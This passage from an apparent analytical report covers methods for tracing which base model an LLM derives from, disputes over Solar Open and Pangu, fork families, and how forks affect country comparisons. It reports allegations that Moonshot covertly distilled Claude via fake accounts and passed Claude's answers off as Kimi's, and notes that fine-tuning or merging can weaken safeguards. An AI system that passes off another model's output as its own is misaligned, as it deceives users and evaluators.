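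Tests of rival methods have a similar weakness. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) compared its method with an adapted version of the older HuRef method on 29 pairs of models. Both methods separated the related pairs from the unrelated ones perfectly, so the test was too easy to show which is better.

Merged models need one more step. Suppose somebody fine-tuned a base x₀ in two ways, producing x₁ and x₂, and then merged the results into y. All four sets of weights are nearly identical, so fitting y directly to the others gives unreliable shares. Bin Adil and Aamir subtract the base first and fit the differences:

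y − x₀ ≈ β₁(x₁ − x₀) + β₂(x₂ − x₀).

Separate fine-tuning runs usually push the weights in almost unrelated directions, so the fit can separate them. The values β₁ and β₂ are the two models' shares in the merge. For one merge with a published recipe, the estimated shares were within 0.011 of the true ones. The tool reports a merge only when using several parents removes at least 30% of the error left by the best single parent. This reduction can reach about 25% even for a model that is not a merge, because an extra parent always improves the fit a little.

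### Testing answers when the weights are unavailable

A company may offer a model only through an API and say that it trained the model from scratch. An outsider can then compare only answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a statistical test for this situation:

1. Choose T short random prompts that have no obvious next word.
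2. Give them to the suspect model, to each candidate base and to a set of control models that are not its ancestors, and record each model's most likely next token.
3. For every candidate and control, calculate μ, the share of prompts on which it chose the same token as the suspect.
4. Take the model with the highest μ. If it is a control, report no match. If it is a candidate, check that its lead over every other model is too large to be chance.

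The last step uses a z-test, which divides the difference between two shares by its standard error. In its usual form,

z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2p(1 − p)/T),

where μᵢ is the share for one of the other models and p is the average of μ and μᵢ. Suppose the suspect agrees with a candidate on 40% of 1,000 prompts, and with the closest control on 34%. Then z is about 2.8, and chance alone would produce a lead that large about three times in 1,000. Because the candidate has to beat many models, Nikolić and colleagues set stricter limits for the more distant ones. The probability has to be below 5% for the closest rival, 2.5% for the next closest, and so on.

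The evaluation used two collections of models from Hugging Face. One had 100 models derived from 10 bases, with 1 to 4 billion parameters each. The other had 383 models derived from 57 bases, each with fewer than 1 billion parameters. Precision is the share of reported matches that were right, and recall is the share of derived models for which the method found the base.

| Prompts | Larger models: precision | Larger models: recall | Smaller models: precision | Smaller models: recall |
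|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With more prompts, the test found more of the true matches, but its precision fell slightly. With enough prompts, it can detect very small similarities, some of which come from similar training data instead of a common base. A significant result shows that the suspect is more like the candidate than like the controls, and descent is only one possible reason.

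The choice of controls therefore matters a great deal. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four random controls, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones. The second collection included models specialised for fields such as medicine or programming. Two medical models may agree simply because both are medical, so the controls should include other models with the same specialism.

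These tests used small models whose makers were not trying to hide anything. Precision would also be lower in a group with fewer derived models, because a larger share of the matches would be false. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) tested a different method on five base models and around 700 suspect models, and reports almost no false positives. The method uses prompts designed to make a base model and the models derived from it prefer the same tokens. It needs either detailed data on token choices or many repeated answers, and some hosts restrict both.

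### When similarity misleads

*REEF* (2024) compares the values inside two networks while they process the same text. It records the values at one layer for each of 200 questions, then makes a table for each model showing how similar the values are for every pair of questions. It scores how closely the two tables agree, from 0 to 1. Comparing tables allows the networks to be different sizes, but the tester needs access to the inside of both. Another problem is that unrelated models can come to represent text in similar ways.

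The original paper reports high scores for derived models and low scores for unrelated ones, but later work found a less clear separation. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compared 14 models from seven families and found that unrelated pairs scored 0.718 on average and always above 0.5. When *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reproduced the method, Qwen2.5-7B and its own chat version scored only 0.816. The method ranked the true base first in 15 of 22 cases and in the top three in 21. It may be useful for drawing up a shortlist, but a high score alone should not settle an accusation. All the critics propose rival methods, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

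Long retraining can cause a test to miss a model's true parent. In Nikolić and colleagues' two collections, the model whose answers were most similar to the suspect's was its true parent in 93% and 89% of cases. Comparing how the spread of the weights changes across layers may still work after continued pretraining, but not if the developer has also changed the number of layers. Failing to find a match therefore doesn't prove that a developer trained a model from scratch.

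A dishonest accuser can also interfere with the test. *SELF* (2025) reports that someone can falsely claim another developer's model by manipulating the inputs that HuRef uses. The method in *SELF* avoids this by using only the weights. If a method needs prompts, a neutral party should choose them, or both sides should agree on them in advance.

### The dispute over Solar Open

On 1 January 2026, Ko Seok-hyun, head of the South Korean start-up Sionic AI, claimed that the Korean company Upstage had built its Solar Open 100B model from GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Upstage was one of five teams in a government programme that required them to train models from scratch, and one team was about to be eliminated. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that Ko had found a 96.8% similarity between parts of the two models' LayerNorm weights,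 which rescale values as they pass through the network.

Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, replied at a public briefing the next day, which Digital Today covered. He said the similarity was a statistical illusion, because LayerNorm weights in independent models naturally have a high cosine similarity. The mathematics supports him. Developers normally set these weights to 1 at the start of training, and most remain positive. If the weights in two independent models have an average of m and a standard deviation of s, their expected cosine similarity is about

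m² / (m² + s²).

With an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.18, this comes to 0.969, almost exactly Ko's figure, so two unrelated models could produce it. Subtracting the average before comparing would lower the expected result for unrelated models to about zero, and a match that remained would be much stronger evidence. Ko could also have reported the same measurement for several models known to be unrelated.

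Some of Kim's other arguments were weaker. He said that LayerNorm makes up only about 0.0004% of the model and that the remaining 99.9996% is completely different from other models. The first figure shows only how little of the model Ko had compared, and checking the rest would take a separate comparison. Kim also said that GLM's tokenizer, with about 150,000 entries, and Solar Open's, with about 196,000, share only about 80,000, or 41%, whereas tokenizers from one family usually share more than 70%. The 41% is a share of Solar Open's vocabulary, and the same overlap is 53% of GLM's. Both figures are below 70%, but that doesn't rule out a fork, because a fork can have a new tokenizer.

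Upstage's best evidence was the training logs and checkpoints that Kim presented. Checkpoints are copies of the weights saved during training. If a model was trained from scratch, its early checkpoints should perform very badly and later ones gradually better, while a fork's would perform well from the start. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* treats such proof of training as a separate research field, alongside watermarks that a developer builds into the weights before release. Faking a full set of checkpoints would be difficult, but outsiders would need to examine the files to rule it out.

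Ko had also pointed to similarities in the code. Kim said that Upstage had used parts of Hugging Face's open-source code to make the model easier to run, and had since corrected the credit. This code is part of the software around the model, so Upstage could have reused it and still trained the weights from scratch. Ko's published evidence did not support the accusation. Digital Today reported that he apologised after the briefing for causing "unnecessary confusion and controversy".

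A dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE ended less clearly. In July 2025 an anonymous group compared the model with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B by measuring the spread of the attention weights in each layer. Across layers, the two models' spreads had a correlation of 0.927, against roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied deriving its model from Qwen. Bin Adil and Aamir say that the group's files later disappeared from the internet and that no neutral party could rerun the analysis.

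This was better evidence than Ko's because it included a comparison with unrelated models and covered much larger parts of the network. But a curve with one value per layer contains little information, and two models can have similarly spread weights without sharing any. A match in the individual weights would be far more convincing, and without one the claim is plausible but unproven.

### How large the families of forks are

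Laufer and colleagues mapped family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. The tree for one of IBM's Granite 3.1 models had 147 members over five generations. IBM's model had 18 direct descendants, five fine-tuned and 13 quantised. Only two of the 18 had descendants of their own. An evaluator who looked only at direct descendants would miss most of this family.

By March 2026 Hugging Face held 2.75 million models, and *TensorDex* found information about the model's family for only 25.8% of them. The most downloaded fifth were better documented, but 54.3% of those still lacked it. If the tags are right, about 710,000 models were in known families. Some of the rest were not built on another model, so the number of undocumented forks is unknown. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) recovered further links between models by combining several kinds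 of information from the model pages.

Models also often lack a model card, the document that describes a model and its uses. Laufer and colleagues found that 67% of models had one, and half of these cards had 238 words or fewer. Descendants' cards tended to be shorter than their parents' and more often used automatically generated text.

Many people download a model from someone other than its original developer. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, examined 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads each. Among models created in the year to August 2025, three groups that mainly repackage other developers' models accounted for more than 22% of downloads. Quantised models rose from 1.1% of downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025. A tester who takes files from one of these groups should first compare them with the original, because a model with the same name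 may have a different precision or template.

### When an altered model counts as new

Nobody can fully test every fork, so evaluators need a rule to decide when the base model's results no longer apply to a fork. One option is to measure how much computing went into the modification. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the AI Act use this approach to decide when a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's legal duties. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses one third of the computing used to train the original model.

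A third of the computing used to train gpt-oss-120b is about 700,000 processor hours, which would cost $1.4 million at $2 an hour. A company can calculate this before it starts work, without running any tests. The amount of computing also roughly limits how much new material a model can have learned.

The amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor guide to changes in its dangerous abilities. In the unlearning experiments, a few weight updates restored suppressed biology knowledge. Merging models needs almost no training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* adds that merging and quantisation can both weaken a model's safeguards, and that a small amount of fine-tuning can make a model much more capable than advertised. Conversely, a company might use far more than a third of the original computing to teach a model Korean without making it any better at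 hacking.

For safety testing, a criterion based on measured capability makes more sense. Let S(f) be the fork's best-effort score on a test, and let Ĉ be the highest score that evaluators got from the original, including any versions they fine-tuned themselves. The fork counts as new on that test if

S(f) − Ĉ > 2 × the standard error of the difference.

Few forks will exceed Ĉ if the evaluators did thorough worst-case fine-tuning on the original, because Ĉ is then already high, but many more forks will need a full evaluation if the evaluators tested only the published weights. Careful testing before release therefore has a practical benefit for developers, since it covers most of what others will build later.

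The capability criterion requires testing each fork, which takes more work than looking up the amount of computing used. Small tests can also miss real gains. If two models each score around 50% on 100 tasks, and the results are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so the fork would have to gain 14 points to count as new. Running both models several times on the same tasks lowers the required gain. If evaluators screen a thousand forks that are all exactly as capable as Ĉ, about 23 would pass the limit by luck, so evaluators should confirm each result on fresh tasks.

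If a fork differs from the original model only in its refusals, the original's capability results may still apply to the fork, but its safeguard results do not. Evaluators should therefore decide separately for each kind of test whether the original's results still apply. They can test forks that used a lot of compute for extra training early, but they should not exempt forks that used little.

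## Comparing countries when models share a base

In March 2026 the American company Anysphere released Composer 2, a coding model for Cursor built on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Composer 2's scores therefore reflect both American and Chinese work, and how a ranking of countries should treat them depends on what the ranking is for.

### What "ahead" can mean

People who ask which country is ahead in AI may have any of four questions in mind, and each calls for a different measure.

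| Question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Who can train a strong base model? | Best score among models that the country's developers trained from scratch |
| Who can improve an existing model? | Gain over the base, with the same base, tests and budget |
| Who has the best model of any kind? | Best score among all models released by the country's organisations |
| Who can run it? | Number of copies that the available processors can serve |

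A finished model's score is only a rough guide to its developer's pretraining, because post-training also affects it. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged that K3 was closer to the frontier in post-training than in pretraining. If he is right, comparing finished models makes Moonshot, K3's developer, look better at pretraining than it is. A fairer test would fine-tune two base models on the same data, but developers don't always publish their base models.

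The amount of computing used to train a model is a poor substitute for a capability score, because it reflects the resources a country's developers have but not how well they use them. Epoch AI estimates that Meta used nearly 13 times as much computing to train Llama 3.1 405B as Moonshot used to train Kimi K2, which came out a year later. Yet Kimi K2 scored 134.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and the Llama model scored 128.1.

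A country can also have a strong model but too few processors to run it. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after introducing Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that publishing the weights lets Moonshot benefit from computing capacity other companies have built. An evaluator can roughly estimate how many copies of a model a country could run by dividing the number of available processors by the number each copy needs. The full version of Amazon's Ergo needs sixteen GB300 processors, so 16,000 of them could run about 1,000 copies.

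### An example with ten models

The next table shows ten invented models. X, Y, Z and W are bases that their developers trained from scratch, and all ten models took the same test.

| Model | Released in | Base | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | China | own | 60 |
| Y | China | own | 55 |
| Z | China | own | 52 |
| Z-2 | China | Z | 54 |
| W | US | own | 50 |
| A | US | X | 63 |
| B | US | X | 64 |
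| C | US | X | 65 |
| K | Korea | Y | 57 |
| J | Japan | X | 61 |

An analyst can count these models in three ways.

| Counting rule | China | US | Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country of the releasing organisation | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Country where each model's base originated | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Number of distinct bases | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The scores are just as ambiguous. The best American release beats the best Chinese one by 65 to 60, but the best Chinese base beats the only American one by 60 to 50. American firms improved X by 4 points on average, and the Japanese firm improved it by 1. Those gains are comparable because they share a starting point. The Korean gain of 2 points is harder to compare with them because it was made on a weaker base, and an extra point may be easier to get at 55 than at 60.

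A company choosing a model can pick C, the best of the ten. A government that wants to know how well its own industry would do if Chinese developers stopped publishing weights should look at W. If they stopped, American firms would still have their copies of X, so the loss would come gradually as X fell behind newer models.

An analyst who applies the origin rule must decide how far back to trace each model. If a Korean firm fine-tuned model C, the new model's immediate base would be American and its original base Chinese. To measure who can train a base, the analyst should trace each model back to weights trained from scratch. If a merged model has several origins, the analyst has to divide the credit among them or list the model separately.

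### Why forks give less evidence than their number suggests

Ten forks of two bases are not ten independent pieces of evidence, because a strength or weakness of the base tends to show up in all its forks. Let n be the number of models, m the number in each family, and ρ the correlation between two scores from the same family. The correlation is 0 if the scores are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. If different families are independent, the average of the n scores is as precise as the average of

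n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent scores. For ten models in two families of five, with a correlation of 0.8,

n_eff = 10 / (1 + 4 × 0.8) ≈ 2.4.

The ten models carry about as much information as 2.4 unrelated ones. An analyst who treated them as independent would report a standard error less than half its true size. The families in the example above have five, two, two and one members. At the same correlation, a simple average of all ten scores is about as precise as an average of 3.4 independent scores.

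The correlation of 0.8 is an assumption. It may be even higher for lightly fine-tuned forks and much lower for models with as much further training as Composer 2. At a correlation of 0.3, two families of five models would count as about 4.5 independent models.

Shared bases can also distort the measured gap between two countries. Suppose X's training data had included the test questions, which added 8 points to its score and to the score of every fork. Three of the four American models are forks of X, so the American average would rise by 6 points. The Chinese average would rise by only 2, because X is the only one of the four Chinese models affected. Contamination in a Chinese base would therefore shift the gap by 4 points in favor of the United States.

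To avoid these errors, an analyst can compare one model per family, or calculate the margin of error by resampling whole families instead of single models. With only four families, the margin would rightly be wide. These corrections are needed when the analyst uses the ten scores to draw conclusions about a country's developers in general, but not when the only question is which of the ten models did best on this test.

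### Forks that cross borders

After users noticed references to Kimi and asked for an explanation, Anysphere confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Lee Robinson, a vice-president at the company, said the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model. By that figure, Anysphere's own training used about three times as much computing as the base, which is about nine times the European Commission's threshold of one third.

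*A technical report on Composer 2* (Rush) describes two stages of training, first further pretraining, mostly on code, and then reinforcement learning in realistic Cursor sessions. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on CursorBench, a 37% improvement over Composer 1.5. Anysphere made the benchmark from its own engineers' coding sessions. Measuring what Anysphere added to its Chinese base model, Kimi K2.5, requires comparing the two models in the same scaffold.

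The successor, Composer 2.5, started from the same Kimi K2.5 weights. Anysphere's own training took 85% of the total computing, including the base's, according to handyai (2026) in *Model Drop*. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the model ranks third on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents. A comparison of countries would count that result as American if it classified models by releasing organisation, but as Chinese if it went by the origin of the base weights.

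A unit of computing does not always add the same amount of ability, so calling Composer 2.5 85% American based on its share of computing could be misleading. The first 15%, used to train the Chinese base, Kimi, may have produced most of the model's general knowledge. A better test would apply Anysphere's training to an American base such as gpt-oss-120b and compare the two results. A much worse result from the American version would mean that Anysphere depended on Kimi, and a nearly equal one would mean that Kimi was only a convenience.

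One developer's models can have different origins. The Japanese company Rakuten built RakutenAI-7B from weights published by France's Mistral and enlarged the vocabulary from 32,000 to 48,000 tokens to handle Japanese more efficiently, according to NVIDIA's *rakuten / rakutenai-7b-instruct*. Rakuten (2025) says it trained a later small model, Rakuten AI 2.0 mini, from scratch.

The origin of Rakuten AI 3.0 is less clear. Rakuten (2026) presented this model of about 700 billion parameters as Japan's largest, and a Japanese government programme paid part of the training cost. The announcement credits "the best from the open source community" without naming a base. Coinlive reports that the model's configuration file refers to "deepseek_v3". This suggests that the base is DeepSeek V3, but Rakuten could also have copied only the design. Until somebody compares the weights, an analyst should mark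 the origin as unknown and calculate the totals both with and without assuming a Chinese base. The origin matters a great deal for judging the subsidy if its purpose was to build up Japan's ability to train large models from scratch, but hardly matters if the purpose was to give Japanese firms a good model in their own language.

American and Chinese companies have also built on each other's models. In early 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek R1 trained further to answer questions on subjects that China censors. DeepSeek had trained several Llama and Qwen models on answers from R1. The Llama versions are Chinese releases built on an American base and distilled from a Chinese model, so a single country label leaves out most of their history.

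### How trackers assign a country

Epoch AI keeps a database of 3,731 models and assigns each to the country or countries of the organisations that developed it. It uses "Multinational" for organisations associated with several countries. By this rule, four of the ten invented models would count as American, four as Chinese, one as Korean and one as Japanese.

Epoch also has a field for the base model, which would allow a count by origin, but only 709 of the models, or 19%, have an entry. A blank can mean that the developer trained the model from scratch or that nobody recorded the base. Training compute is also hard to add up, because Epoch defines it as pretraining plus fine-tuning. If a fork's figure includes the original pretraining, the total for A, B and C would count X's pretraining three times and credit it to the United States. Epoch's separate field for fine-tuning compute would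 help, but only 7% of the models have an entry.

Organisations that work in several countries make country comparisons harder even when no model is a fork. Epoch lists Google DeepMind under both the United Kingdom and the United States. In June 2025 the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 146.1 on Epoch's index, against 144.2 for OpenAI's o3. A ranking that gave full credit to every listed country would have counted Gemini 2.5 Pro as a British model that outscored o3.

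Our World in Data's chart of large AI systems assigns each model to the country where its authors' main organisation is located. The chart uses Epoch's data, so its agreement with Epoch's own totals does not independently confirm them.

A dataset on Hugging Face handles forks better, because it has one country column for the organisation that uploaded a model and another for the organisation behind the model it derives from. But entries in the second column can be debatable. One French user's model derives from CamemBERT, a French-language model, and the dataset assigns that origin to Facebook and the United States. Facebook researchers helped make CamemBERT, but so did the French institute Inria, whose team hosts the files.

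### Separating the country from the openness of the weights

Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight and most of the leading American ones are closed, so comparing Kimi K3 with Claude Fable mixes a difference between countries with a difference in how companies release models. An analyst can separate the two by comparing open models with open ones and closed models with closed ones. Scores from early 2025 in Epoch AI's index show how much this changes the result.

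| Comparison | Models | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Closed US with open Chinese | o3 and Qwen3-235B | US ahead by 8.7 |
| Open with open | Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B | China ahead by 2.0 |
| Closed with closed | o3-mini and Qwen2.5-Max | US ahead by 7.9 |
| Closed with open, within the US | o3 and Llama 4 Maverick | Closed ahead by 10.6 |
| Closed with open, within China | Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek-V3 | Closed ahead by 0.2 |

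The models in each row came out within about five weeks of each other. China led among these open models and trailed among the closed ones. The gap between the closed models is partly because o3-mini reasons at length before answering and Qwen2.5-Max does not. China's closed model was no better than its open one, whereas the American companies kept much stronger models closed.

Publishing weights does not make a model worse. An open-weight model can trail a closed one because its developer could not build a better model or chose not to publish it. The American open-weight scores of 2025 are weak evidence of what American companies could build, since OpenAI and Google kept their best models closed.

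The same method works on the Progress Index scores that Raschka reported for December 2026: 368 for Claude Fable 5.2, 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 323 for Amazon's Ergo. The gap between Claude and Kimi was therefore

31 = 45 − 14,

where 45 is the lead of the best closed American model over the best open American one, and 14 is the Chinese lead among open models. A reader who cares about downloadable models would conclude that China was ahead, and one who cares about the best model of any kind that the United States was. For the missing comparison, an analyst would need the score of China's best closed model on the same index.

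Composer is a closed American model, so this sorting would count its score for the American closed group, even though it began as Chinese open weights. An analyst should exclude forks of foreign bases from both groups when comparing countries' ability to train a base model, and include them when comparing countries' best products.

The test conditions have to match as well. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American hosts' safeguards when they compared K3 with closed models. Their result is therefore better evidence of what each country's developers can build than of what the public can use.

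### The distillation allegations over Kimi K3

Distillation alone does not make a model a fork, but it matters when judging who could have trained the model without help. American companies and officials have accused Moonshot of relying on distillation.

In February 2026 Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting Claude's answers through networks of fake accounts. Anthropic attributed more than 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*.

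Moonshot released K3 in mid-July. Within a week, Michael Kratsios, who leads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, claimed that the company had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. He also claimed that Moonshot had obtained Nvidia's GB300 servers or used them in Thailand. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* notes that he did not explain how the government knew about the distillation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) points out that the administration also defended open weights and "legitimate" distillation, so its objection was to covert copying.

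Anthropic gave a fuller account in September. It alleges that Moonshot sent nearly 300,000 requests from Kimi's customers to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts and passed off the answers as Kimi's, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. Anthropic believes Moonshot then trained on those answers. Xataka's *Anthropic ha pillado a China copiando Claude* puts Moonshot's total at more than 23 million requests between May and July.

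OpenAI made a similar accusation on 30 September. It said it had disrupted a campaign dating back to July to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It linked a core group of the accounts involved to people connected with Moonshot. Unnamed sources later told The Information that Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's answers to train K3.1 Pro. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* says no independently published logs or training data support the claims about Astra.

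Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation but declined to comment on Anthropic's September report, according to IBTimes UK. China's Ministry of Commerce said in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that the American accusations lacked evidence and were a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It named none of those companies and gave no evidence of its own. Researchers quoted in Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) also pointed to the lack of evidence, and some credited K3's technical innovations.

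The ministry also argued that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them. This somewhat weakens the claim about Fable, which Anthropic had released only shortly before K3. Moonshot could hardly have used Fable's answers for most of K3's pretraining. It could still have used them in the last stage of post-training, and it could have used answers from older Claude models over a longer period.

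Showing that K3's ability came from Claude requires evidence that Moonshot collected Claude's answers and trained K3 on them, and that this training made a large difference. Anthropic's logs can be evidence of the collection, but not of what Moonshot did with the answers on its own machines. Anthropic's account is specific enough to take seriously, although Anthropic competes with Moonshot and outsiders cannot check the records. The customer requests also went mainly to Claude Opus, so they do not directly support Kratsios's claim about Fable.

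K3's own answers also provide some evidence. Soon after the release, a screenshot circulated in which K3 called itself Claude. The Insider reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research then found that it did so in a significant share of its answers. A model can pick up this habit from Claude's answers on the public internet, so the habit does not prove deliberate distillation. If Moonshot was forwarding requests to Claude, some of those answers may also have come from Claude. Testers can rule out forwarding by running the published weights on their own machines and asking the same questions. If K3 still calls itself Claude, the habit comes from its training. Testers should also compare K3 with other models of the same age, since similar public text was available for training them.

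The Decoder treats K3's weak hacking scores as support for the allegation. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so K3 would have learned little about exploits from Claude's answers. The scores fit that account, but they also have simpler explanations. Exploits are hard to write, and Moonshot may have trained K3 less on hacking or removed such material, as it did with K3.1 Pro. A better test would compare K3 with Chinese models whose developers had not used Claude, on several subjects that Claude's filters block and several that they allow. If K3 was distilled from Claude, it should be weaker than those models across the blocked subjects.

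Nobody outside Moonshot can directly measure how much the answers helped. If the 23 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total 46 billion tokens, which is small compared with the trillions developers use in pretraining but large for post-training. Mowshowitz thinks distillation from Claude clearly contributed but was "nothing close to the whole story". He notes that a preliminary, unofficial estimate of K3's score on Epoch's index falls exactly on the trend line for Chinese models. That is evidence against a sudden jump caused by Fable. Distillation may still have contributed a lot, though, because earlier Chinese models on the same line may have benefited from it too.

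Proof of large-scale distillation would weaken the claim that Moonshot could have reached K3's level independently, and would suggest that Chinese progress depends partly on access to American models. But it would not change what people can do with the downloaded weights, so defenders should plan for the same attacks either way.

Forwarding would matter more than distillation to an evaluator, because it would make scores obtained through Moonshot's service unreliable. A tester who sent questions to Kimi between May and July may have received Claude's answers to some of them. Repeating the test on the published weights would fix this.

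Anthropic's newer defences may provide better evidence of whether Chinese developers depend on Claude. The company says the defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If Chinese developers relied heavily on Claude, their progress should slow. Because of the reported move to OpenAI's models, a slowdown would be informative only if OpenAI's defences were also working.

### Tests by Chinese institutes

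CAISI is part of the US government, which is a party to this dispute, so results from Chinese institutes are a useful check on its findings. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk assessment of models from both countries. No model crossed the lab's early-warning line for hacking, but the lab could not rule out that most had crossed its line for biology and chemistry. The assessment sorted models by risk and did not rank countries, and stronger models have since replaced those it tested.

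CAISI can download Kimi K3, but Anthropic does not allow people in China to use Claude. A Chinese institute would therefore need Anthropic's permission and a version of Claude with the filters off to repeat CAISI's tests in full. It could still run CAISI's public benchmarks on Kimi K3 with the same settings. If its scores matched CAISI's, any remaining dispute would be about the American models' scores or the choice of tests.
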